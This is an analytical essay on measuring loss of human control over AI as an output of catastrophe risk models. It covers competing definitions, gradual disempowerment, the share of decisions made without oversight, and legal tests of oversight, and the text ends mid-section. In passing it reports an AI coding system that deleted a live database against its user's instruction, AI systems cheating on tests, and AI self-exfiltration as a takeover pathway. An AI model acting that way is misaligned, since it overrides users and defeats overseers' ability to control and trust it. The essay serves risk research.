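# Measuring loss of human control as an output of AI risk models

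## What a risk model outputs, and what losing control means

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of rare and damaging events. Insurers have used such models since the late 1980s to estimate what hurricanes, earthquakes and floods could cost them, and governments use them to plan for disasters. The models output a size of loss, in a unit such as dollars or deaths, and a frequency, which is the number of events of that size expected per year.

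Regulators now want something similar for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to model and estimate four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET. Money is a fairly obvious unit for losses from a cyberattack, but loss of control has no agreed unit. Candidates include the share of important decisions that no person effectively checks, how hard it is to take back a delegated task, and how few people hold the power to decide. Judging these candidates requires knowing what the unit is for.

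### From simulated events to a yearly loss

A modeller starts with a list of simulated events, each with an expected number of occurrences per year. Real lists contain tens of thousands of events. For each event, the model computes a physical intensity at every location, such as the wind speed at each address during a storm. It then looks up the exposure, meaning the things that could be harmed (in this example, houses and their values), and applies a vulnerability curve, which converts wind speed into the share of a house's value that the storm destroys. The model multiplies the exposure by that share to get the loss for the event.

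Take an invented coastal town with houses worth $1,000 million and only three possible storms:

| Event | Expected number per year | Share of value lost | Loss | Number per year × loss | Yearly chance of a storm at least this costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate storm | 0.100 | 2% | $20m | $2m | 11.7% |
| Severe storm | 0.020 | 15% | $150m | $3m | 2.4% |
| Extreme storm | 0.004 | 50% | $500m | $2m | 0.4% |

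The fifth column adds up to $7 million, the average annual loss. This is the sum of λ × L over all events, where λ is the expected number of times an event occurs per year and L is the loss each time. An insurer covering the whole town would need to collect at least that much a year to break even over the long run.

The last column gives the exceedance probability. For $150 million, this is 1 − e^(−0.024), or about 2.4%, where 0.024 is the combined rate of all storms that cost at least that much (0.020 + 0.004). The formula assumes that storms arrive independently and at a steady rate. This column is useful because the average doesn't distinguish frequent moderate losses from rare extreme ones. The extreme storm adds no more to the average than the moderate one does, but only the extreme storm could bankrupt the insurer. A second version of the curve uses the total loss in a year, so two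 moderate storms in the same year count as $40 million.

This example implicitly assumes that each storm begins and ends, so one can count storms, and that the town rebuilds, so next year's exposure is $1,000 million again.

### What the unit has to do

Nothing in this arithmetic depends on dollars. One could put deaths in the loss column, or flooded hectares, or some quantity of lost control. But whatever goes there needs five things:

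- A unit, so that a loss of 20 means the same for every event and twice as much as a loss of 10.
- A baseline, because a loss is a difference between what people had and what they have left.
- A value for every event on the list. A blank is not a zero, and a single blank leaves the average undefined.
- A rule for adding up, across the people whom one event harms and across the events of one year.
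- Something observable, so that someone could check the figure against a real case.

Money meets all five, though imperfectly (a repair bill doesn't measure the loss of a family photograph in a flood). Proposed scales for loss of control tend to fail the first or the fourth. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, uses a graded scale. Its Level 5 is a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms, with ineffective corrections and large-scale harm. Such a scale ranks incidents, which is useful for deciding whom to alert. But two incidents at Level 2 do not add up to one at Level 4, and an average annual loss of 0.3 levels has no meaning.

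### Two definitions and a deleted database

Measuring loss of control requires knowing which incidents count as loss of control, and the two most prominent definitions differ on this.

Samwald and colleagues define the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition does not require the loss to last. They list difficulty of reversal among the contributing features of systemic risks in general, but do not make it a condition.

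The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, has a much higher bar for loss of control. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The first edition, from January 2025, said "no clear path to regaining control", which many later papers still quote. The new wording includes cases where people could regain control only with enormous effort, whereas the old wording left it unclear whether those cases counted. The new wording also makes the definition depend on how costly recovery is, without specifying how much is extreme.

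Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite a coding system that wiped a service's entire live database although its user had told it to change nothing. The case fits the Code's definition because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it does not fit the Report's because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues were working with the 2025 wording, and the result is the same under the 2026 wording. Bengio and colleagues also explicitly separate their scenarios from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems.

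The Report and the Code probably differ because they serve different purposes. Developers who follow the Code have to look for problems while they are still small, whereas the Report's section is about the worst outcomes. Rival camps are a less likely explanation, since Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the Code's working groups. The difference may also be smaller than the wording suggests. Samwald and colleagues want doubtful cases interpreted using the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which involves a significant impact on the EU market, so a single deleted database would be very unlikely to qualify.

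The choice between them still greatly affects which events a modeller includes. Taken literally, the Code's wording covers frequent and mostly minor incidents, including every time a system cheats on a test that its user wanted it to take honestly. The Report's wording covers only hypothetical events, so the modeller has to estimate their rates by some method other than counting.

Both definitions are also tests that an incident passes or fails, so neither measures how large a loss of control is. A model built directly on the Code's definition would assign the same value, 1, to the database incident and to a worldwide takeover. Stix and colleagues respond by grading scenarios for severity and persistence, which is a step towards measuring the size of a loss.

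Other definitions don't settle whether the database deletion counts as loss of control. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes models that diverge from authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. The operator failed to prevent the deletion but could have prevented a second one, so the answer depends on whether one assesses control just before or just after the deletion.

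Stix and colleagues found that older industries use "loss of control" for quite different things, from a skidding car to a missing radioactive source, and often for several things within one industry. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flightpath. That definition is close to ideal for a modeller because the intended path provides a baseline and instruments record the departure. But none of these definitions carries over to a general-purpose AI system, which has no single intended path to serve as a baseline.

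### Control over what, and for whom

These definitions mostly concern control over an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong starting point. People want to steer machines because they want other things, such as a reliable food supply, and they can lose those things even if no machine escapes. They therefore define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

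The definition excludes two kinds of goals. The first is goals that nobody can reliably achieve, such as winning the lottery honestly. Failing to achieve one of these is not a loss of control. The second is outcomes that will happen whatever people do. People may want the sun to rise tomorrow, but they don't control whether it does.

On this account, someone is in control only if four conditions are met, most of which an office thermostat illustrates. Someone must be able to set the goal, such as 20°C give or take two degrees, and change it later. The system must repeatedly sense, decide and intervene. A thermostat does this by reading the temperature, comparing it with the target and switching the heating on or off. The system also needs enough capacity to handle changes in its surroundings, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system lacks it if the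 heater is too weak for a blizzard or the thermostat takes only one reading a year. Finally, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must fit the larger one. For example, a delivery company controls its deliveries only if its drivers want to arrive on time, either for their own reasons or because they get a bonus for it.

AI can break any of these. In one of the paper's examples, a court is swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges lose some ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system has gained any power over verdicts. A measure that covered only the power held by AI systems would not record this loss.

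Control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and this is the part of the account that matters most for measurement. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy, with operational goals at the bottom, then tactical and strategic goals, and ideals at the top. Losing control at one level does not necessarily mean losing it at the levels above. The firm whose database disappears has lost control of an operation, but it can still decide which markets to enter.

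Suppose the delivery company lets software choose the routes, and parcels arrive more punctually. The company now has more control over its goal, but the drivers, who used to choose their own roads, have less. Control has moved from one holder to another. The storm model hardly faces this problem, because a hurricane destroys property rather than transferring it. A modeller who adds up only the losses of control will overstate the total, but subtracting the company's gain would hide the drivers' loss. The exposure table therefore has to list whose control is at stake and over which goals, and the rule for adding up losses has to cover transfers.

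For narrow goals, the definition nearly supplies a unit for measuring loss of control. Chin and colleagues mention equipment that engineers want to keep within its operating conditions 95% of the time. A fall from 95% to 80% could be treated as a loss of 15 percentage points. This measure has a baseline, and anyone with the equipment's log file can observe the fall.

Control is harder to measure for goals that matter more. What counts as "plausible" or "reliable" depends on context, and the paper deliberately leaves both to whoever sets the goal. People who give up on goals they can no longer reach will achieve a high share of the rest, so a success rate alone would show them in excellent control. The definition guards against this by counting the ability to set goals separately, and the paper lists giving up after a first failure among the ways to lose that ability. But it is much harder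 to observe whether people could have chosen a different goal than whether they achieved the one they chose.

The definition is also very broad. The paper that proposes it accepts that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, at levels of AI far below superintelligence. A risk model that used the definition would need to set a minimum size for the events it counts, or most of them would be minor ones such as late parcels.

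A more basic objection is that people never controlled large social systems, and so have no control to lose. Chin and colleagues discuss a version in which outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. They reply that this is largely a difference of framing, because someone who can observe a system and intervene so that results reliably tend the way they want has control, even if it is imperfect. This seems right, and imperfect control is enough of a baseline for measuring loss. But the baseline has to be a definite amount, and their reply gives no way to determine how much control a parliament or an electorate has today.

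### A loss without an event

The hardest case for a catastrophe model is a loss of control without any incident. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society as AI replaces human work and judgement in many small steps, with no takeover and no sudden jump in what AI can do.

The argument is roughly that economies and states currently produce much of what people want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, both reasons weaken. Firms that insist on human oversight lose out to firms that drop it. A government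 funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens and has less incentive to represent them. These effects also reinforce each other, since companies with growing economic power can use it to shape policy and public opinion, which increases that power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. The relative case shows why money is a poor measure of control. Average incomes might rise every year while people lose control, and a model that measured control in dollars would show a gain. Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions, which helps here because people don't control comfort that they would have whatever they did.

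No AI system has to disobey anyone in this story. Each owner might still be able to direct, modify and shut down their model, yet people as a whole would end up with little ability to shape the outcomes that matter to them. Here, human disempowerment means that lasting decline in ability, whether or not an AI system misbehaved.

Researchers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment belongs under loss of control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues include pathways ranging from gradual disempowerment to an AI that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's control. Bengio and colleagues mainly discuss active loss of control, which they distinguish from a passive kind that comes from over-reliance on AI. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain.

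There is a technical reason to treat loss of control separately. The amount of control people hold is a state that has some level at every moment and may drift, whereas a storm is an event with a date and an end. If an index of human control in some domain, scaled from 0 to 1, fell by 0.02 a year for twenty years, from 0.90 to 0.50, it would be unclear how many events to count.

The exceedance curve depends on how the modeller divides the same losses into events. Counting each year as an event gives twenty losses of 0.02, while counting each decade gives two losses of 0.20. The average annual loss is 0.02 either way, but a loss of 0.10 or more never happens in the first version and happens about once in ten years in the second.

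Reinsurers face a mild version of this problem and settle by contract what counts as one event, commonly all wind damage within 72 hours. This works because calm weather usually separates storms, but a steady decline in human control has no similar breaks to show where one event ends and the next begins.

One could instead define the event as the moment when the index falls below a threshold. The catastrophe would then come in year twenty with a threshold of 0.50, or in year fifteen with 0.60, though nobody would notice anything special in either year. The threshold also brings back the storm model's second hidden assumption, that the town rebuilds after each storm and can therefore lose $7 million a year indefinitely. An index that starts at 0.90 can lose 0.02 a year for at most 45 years, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be effectively irreversible.

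A more natural output for a state would be the probability that control is below a given level in a given year, such as below 0.60 in 2040. Like an exceedance curve, this gives a probability for each threshold, but it does not require counting events. However, it is not a frequency, and one could not simply add it to figures for cyberattacks or pandemics.

The state can also enter an event model as part of the vulnerability. People who have stopped practising a skill are worse at catching a machine's mistakes, so the same malfunction would do more damage after ten years of skill loss than before it. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers expect similar effects: weaker decision-making skills could impair oversight of AI in critical sectors, and many small losses of autonomy could add up until they cross a threshold. They call these possibilities highly speculative and find that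 methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects are lacking.

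## The share of consequential decisions made without human oversight

The most direct way to quantify human control is to measure the share of important decisions that no person effectively oversees. If a country's banks decide a million loan applications in a year and people properly check 400,000 of them, that share is 60%. The other 40% could serve as a control index of 0.40 for lending. Repeating the count a year later would show whether the share had changed, so the measure suits slow declines in control, which event-based models handle badly.

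The share of decisions made without human oversight depends on what counts as one decision, which decisions are consequential, what total to divide by, and how much more weight a large decision gets than a small one. Reasonable people could disagree on any of these choices enough to change the result by tens of percentage points.

### What counts as one decision

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. Software rejects 450 of them before anyone reads their applications, and a manager reads the other 50 and hires one person. The employer might count only the hire as a decision, and because a person made it, the share made without human oversight would be 0%. If each applicant's outcome counts as a decision, the share is 90%, because software made 450 of the 500 decisions alone.

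Laws on automated decisions generally count decisions per person. This seems right for measuring control, since none of the 450 applicants had a human to persuade. But this unit covers only decisions about identifiable individuals, so it leaves out a company's decision to close a factory, which can affect thousands of people without being about any one of them.

Scores also make decisions harder to count. A credit bureau may compute a score that a bank then uses to refuse a loan. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. One refusal can therefore involve two decisions by two companies, and a tally needs a rule to avoid counting both. The simplest rule is probably to count only the final outcome for the applicant.

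If a bank's board sets a minimum score and software applies it to 10,000 applicants, people chose the policy but nobody reviewed the individual cases. In the hierarchy of goals that Chin and colleagues describe, the board has kept strategic control while the bank's staff have lost operational control. Counting cases measures only the loss of operational control, so a modeller who cares about both levels has to track separately who sets the rules.

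### Which decisions are consequential

The best-known legal test is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The test can apply to decisions in any part of life, but someone has to judge for each type of decision whether the effect is significant enough.

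The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses a list instead. A decision is consequential if it concerns a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for something in one of seven domains:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

Prices and other terms also count if they are bad enough to limit someone's access in practice. Routine scheduling, advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention do not count.

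A list makes counting much easier, but legislators choose what goes on it for reasons that have little to do with measuring control. The state's original 2024 law, which never took effect, covered legal services, but the new one doesn't, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026). Government services are on the list, yet state officials believe the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports. The count would then leave out a state agency whose software cuts off someone's benefits. It would also leave out a bank whose fraud filter freezes an account, even if the customer can't pay the rent that week. Risk modelers have no reason to copy these exemptions, though a legislature may have good reasons to spare companies the paperwork in such cases.

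The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado adopted the detailed regulations in November 2026, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Enforcement may come later or not at all, because the AI company xAI has challenged the Act in court. A court order prevents the Attorney General from enforcing the Act until 14 days after a ruling on any motion by xAI to block it.

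### How much AI involvement is too much

The laws also differ on which of these decisions belong in the numerator. Article 22 applies to decisions based solely on automation, although guidance from European regulators treats a token human sign-off as no involvement. California's rules similarly exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. Colorado's Act has no such exclusion, as Mondaq notes. It applies whenever a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) summarises an October 2026 draft of the regulations, under which officials would presume such influence whenever the decision-maker sees the tool's score and the decision matches it. The presumption would apply to a promotion even if the manager had also interviewed every candidate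 and read their files.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. Software decides 300 alone, and a clerk accepts its recommendation on another 200 without opening the files. Loan officers study the remaining 500 with the software's score on their screens and agree with it 450 times. The share of decisions made without meaningful human review is then 50% (500 decisions), but a count based on Colorado's draft presumption gives 95% (950 decisions), unless the bank can rebut the presumption.

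Only the 50% figure measures oversight. An officer who reads a file carefully and agrees with an accurate score has not lost control. Colorado's broader test suits its purpose, which is mostly to tell people when software played a part in a decision about them.

The Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review is useful for the narrower count. It requires that the reviewer have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence, know enough about the tool's limits and main factors to understand its output, and not default to that output. These conditions cover only the reviewer and the procedure, so a separate test is needed to find out whether such reviewers catch mistakes.

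### Weighting by stakes

Even within Colorado's seven domains, a refused operation matters more than a slightly dearer insurance policy. The usual remedy is to give each decision a weight. Let wᵢ be the weight of decision i, and let aᵢ be 1 if no person effectively oversaw it and 0 otherwise. The weighted share is

S = Σ(wᵢ × aᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where both sums run over all consequential decisions, including those that involve no AI.

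Suppose a domain has 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are small with a weight of 1 and 100 are large with a weight of 50. AI alone makes 700 of the small ones and 10 of the large ones, and people properly oversee the rest. The raw share of decisions made without oversight is 710 / 1,000, or 71%. The weighted share is (700 × 1 + 10 × 50) / (900 × 1 + 100 × 50), which is 1,200 / 5,900, or about 20%. The weighted share is much lower because people still oversee 90 of the 100 large decisions, but a reader who saw only the raw share might conclude that AI runs most of the domain.

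The two figures are also sensitive to different kinds of change. If AI takes over the remaining 200 small decisions, the raw share rises from 71% to 91%, while the weighted share rises only from 20% to 24%. If AI instead takes over ten more large decisions, the raw share rises only to 72%, but the weighted share rises to 29%.

The trouble is that nobody has measured the 50. With the same 1,000 decisions and the same division of labour, the result depends heavily on that number:

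| Weight of a large decision | Weighted share made by AI alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 500 | 11% |

One option is to weight decisions by the money involved, which works tolerably for loans or company spending but makes one expensive mortgage count for more than dozens of evictions. Other options are the number of people affected and how hard the decision would be to undo. None of these determines how much a refused operation should count relative to a refused university place, so whoever builds the measure has to decide. It would be sensible to publish the share for a range of weights, as in the table, and to draw only conclusions that hold across the whole range.

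### A denominator that grows

AI takes over existing decisions and also creates new ones, because automated decisions take little time or labor. A shop that once reviewed its prices every month can let software reset them every hour, and each reset is arguably a decision.

If AI added 9,000 new small decisions to the 1,000 above and nothing else changed, the raw share would rise from 71% to 97% and the weighted share from 20% to 68%. Either increase would look like a collapse of human control, even though people would still make the same 290 decisions as before and would have lost no control.

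Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem because the things people buy keep changing, so they price a fixed basket of goods. One could likewise fix a basket of decisions that people made in some base year and track who makes them now. The basket would miss new decisions that matter, such as hourly changes to a delivery driver's pay. Someone would therefore have to revise it occasionally, and each revision would partly break the comparison with earlier years.

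The denominator, the total number of consequential decisions, is also the part with the fewest records. Colorado's Act will require companies to keep records for at least three years after a consequential decision, and Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) describes an August proposal under which they might also have to preserve evidence of independent human judgement. These records could eventually give researchers a decent numerator. But the duties apply only to companies that use covered technology, so an employer who reads every application on paper has nothing to record under the Act, even though those decisions belong in the total.

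### A million tool calls

The largest direct study of human involvement so far covers AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, for example by running a program or sending a message. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or individual uses of a tool, from the service through which Anthropic's customers build products on its Claude models. Claude classified each call from the surrounding context. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

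Anthropic's manual checks suggest that AI acts alone more than 27% of the time, the figure obtained by subtracting the company's estimate of human involvement from 100%. When Claude classified a call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance when the text that an agent was processing came from a person who wasn't steering it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement. That bound accounts only for classification errors, and the estimates could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see.

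A more serious limit is that a tool call is not the same as a consequential decision. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and some of the riskiest appeared to be security tests rather than real actions. A coding agent that edits files 200 times in an afternoon also counts 200 times as much as an agent that cancels someone's insurance with one message. The sample is a fairly good measure of the volume of agent activity at one company, but we can infer little from it about how many refusals or dismissals people oversee.

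The headline percentages also do not show whether people oversee the actions that matter. The irreversible 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, and the totals of 73% and 0.8% would be the same whether a person was involved in all of those calls or none. Calculating a weighted share requires data on how oversight varies with the stakes. Anthropic partly addresses this by plotting average risk against average autonomy for groups of similar actions. Only a few groups score high on both, but a group with a low average risk can still include a dangerous call.

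The most informative result for weighting is that some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on high-complexity ones, such as writing a compiler. Weighting lowered the share in the worked case above because people had kept the large decisions, but it could raise the share here. If 900 of 1,000 calls were simple with a weight of 1 and 100 were complex with a weight of 50, nobody would be involved in 117 of the simple calls and 33 of the complex ones. The raw share would be 15% and the weighted share 30%.

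That calculation uses complexity to measure stakes, which is doubtful. Changing one line in a hospital's dosing software is easier than writing a compiler but more dangerous, because it could kill patients. The study's own risk scores, from 1 to 10, have the same weakness as the graded scales for loss of control, even though they seem to be better weights than complexity. A score twice as high doesn't necessarily mean twice the risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2, but it would be odd to count one retrieved record as two trades. Anthropic describes the scores as comparative indicators and advises against reading much into any single value. The scale also can't express a ratio above ten to one, so it couldn't represent the weight of 50 in the worked case.

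### Two other sources of figures

Anthropic has also measured how much of its own AI research and development Claude leads. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, and the company has an obvious interest in the result, so the exact level should be treated with some caution. But a rise of that size in six months would mean that a measure updated once a year could miss most of a transition.

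The index counts work rather than decisions, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads, so entering the 26% as the share of decisions made without oversight would be a mistake. The figure may indicate growing pressure on the supervisors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company as Claude produces more code. When review limits the pace of other work, the easiest way to speed up is to review less carefully.

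The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, including social media, to give users a statement of reasons when removing a post or suspending an account. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. These data are close to what the measure requires, because they cover decisions made by people as well as by software.

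Platforms file a statement in the EU's DSA Transparency Database only when they restrict something, so the total omits every case in which software examined a post and left it up. Platforms also report their own level of automation, and "partially automated" could describe review by a moderator who thinks hard about each case or one who clicks through hundreds an hour. The stakes vary widely, from a deleted joke to a suspended account on which someone's business depends. None of these decisions would count as consequential under Colorado's AI Act, which excludes content moderation.

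Under the Digital Services Act, platforms also report total numbers of complaints and reversals, separately from the database. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone, so a person must take part. Suppose that software removes 1,000 posts, 20 users complain, and staff restore six of the posts. The 30% reversal rate is not the software's error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to complain, and some whose posts were wrongly removed never do. The 980 uncontested removals should count as decisions made without human oversight, since nobody reviewed them, even though the users could have appealed.

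### Indicators for whole societies

Legal definitions and company logs both miss most of what worried Kulveit and colleagues, who propose separate indicators for economies, cultures and states.

For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, how much AI systems spend without human supervision, and AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital. For culture, it suggests tracking the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by people rather than AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. Its political indicators include the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security forces, how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it.

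Unsupervised AI spending is probably the most practical of these measures. Dividing it by all company spending gives the share of spending decisions made by unsupervised AI, weighted by dollar value, and accounting systems already record total spending. The fraction of major corporate decisions covers factory closures and investments that consumer law leaves out, but it needs agreed definitions of "major" and "primarily". For example, it is unclear whether AI "primarily" made a decision when a chief executive asked an AI system for a plan and adopted it unchanged, because the executive formally made the decision.

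The complexity of legislation is a weaker proxy for loss of human control because it could increase for many reasons other than AI. Tax codes, for example, became incomprehensible to most citizens long before AI. The share of content made by humans could also mislead, since people might write most content while recommendation software selects what anyone sees.

Kulveit and colleagues also ask how changes in one area affect the others, for example whether AI takes part in lobbying and so helps turn economic power into political power. A single averaged share would hide these effects. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website built on the same idea, collects indicators of AI's influence across economic, cultural and social systems, along with related news. Because it keeps the indicators separate, it doesn't have to invent weights for combining them, but it also provides no single number that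 a risk model could use. The indicators also track AI's influence, which is not quite the same as people's loss of control.

### Whether adoption is disempowerment

All of these figures measure how much people hand over to AI. An online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that handing work over need not be a loss. If everyone used AI to write all their code, many people would consider that good because the AI would be doing valuable work for them. A measure that rises whenever people use a helpful tool would then count a benefit as a harm.

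Some evidence supports this view. Among Anthropic staff, the success rate of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled on the hardest tasks between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Among customers, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A count of approved actions would suggest that they had given up control, but they may just have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems.

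However, this evidence comes from programming, where oversight is easier because people can run the code and see whether it works. Checking a legal argument or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it. The study also relied on Claude to judge whether the tasks succeeded, and it acknowledges that the increase in interruptions might reflect harder projects rather than better monitoring.

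The objection gets stronger with scale. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* describes one of the futures Anthropic has sketched, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while humans keep control of the direction. If that work involves as many decisions as 10,000 people would have made, and each of the 100 can properly review as many decisions as one worker used to make, they can oversee at most 1% of the total. The share without oversight would be 99% or more, even though Anthropic presents this as a future where people remain in charge. It would be just as high if those 100 people had lost control of the company altogether.

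The share can't measure loss of control on its own, but the objection is less convincing as a reason to ignore it. The objection tends to rest on the assumption that the person who delegates is also the person whose control is at stake. That is true of a programmer using a coding agent, but not of a loan applicant, who is in the same position as the drivers whose company let software choose their routes. The applicant might still get a faster or fairer answer, but that doesn't give them control. All the decisions that Article 22 and Colorado's Act cover are like the loan applicant's, since both laws protect the people whom a decision is about. Reporting two shares would therefore help, one for decisions that people delegate about their own affairs and one for decisions that others delegate about them, because the objection applies much less to the second.

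Even when people delegate decisions about their own affairs, the choice may not be entirely free, given the competitive pressure to drop oversight that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They acknowledge that they have no method for distinguishing helpful augmentation from harmful displacement, and list how to do so as an open research question.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing adoption figures by interviewing users, asking whether they feel disempowered, or checking how well they can predict what a system will do. On this account, an artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, while someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results is doing something closer to curation. The same test separates cases that a simple count would get backwards. The count would record human oversight when an insurance clerk approves a recommendation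 every ten seconds, but not when a programmer lets an agent work for an hour, even though a programmer who knows roughly what the agent will produce and stops it when it goes astray has arguably kept control of the task.

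## Testing whether human oversight is effective

Calculating the share of decisions made without human oversight requires knowing which decisions people oversee. The worked case of 1,000 decisions assumed that people properly oversaw 290 of them. But a clerk who approves everything leaves the same records as one who studies every file and agrees each time. Their decisions differ only when the AI is wrong, so a test of oversight has to measure what reviewers do in those cases.

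### Legal tests of human involvement

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text consolidated to July 2026, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly summarises the article as a list of things overseers should be able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it.

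The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them catches 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Since both see the same two similar faces, they would probably miss many of the same errors, so the real figure would be between 40% and 64%.

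California's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules exempt decisions that involve a human reviewer who meets three conditions, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

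An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the scope after public comments, partly to simplify compliance. The exemption gives businesses a reason to appoint reviewers who satisfy the conditions on paper.

These tests can rule out some reviewers without an experiment, such as a clerk who has no authority to change a decision. But like Colorado's definition of meaningful human review, they don't show whether a reviewer catches mistakes. Someone could meet all three Californian conditions, spend ten minutes on each file and still accept every wrong recommendation.

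### What a review adds

For yes-or-no decisions, three quantities determine how much a review improves accuracy. Let e be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer mistakenly overturns. The review changes the share of correct decisions by

c × e − f × (1 − e)

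Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong recommendations and overturns 1% of right ones. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the review raises accuracy by 4.0 − 0.9 = 3.1 percentage points. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same review lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.98 = −0.18), because there are fewer errors to correct and more right recommendations to overturn.

The company may still be right to keep the reviewer, because some errors do more harm than others, and catching one wrongful eviction could justify several needless delays. For measuring control, c matters most, since effective oversight means that people detect wrong decisions and change them. But c is meaningless without f, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a c of 100%.

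Estimating c and f requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. One fairly good method is to have experts decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the AI's recommendation, and compare their answers with the logs. This is expensive, and experts disagree with each other, so people often use override rates, planted errors or review time instead.

### Override rates

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Override rates are cheap because companies can calculate them from logs without knowing the right answers. This is also why they can mislead. Here are three invented reviewers who each override 20 of 1,000 recommendations:

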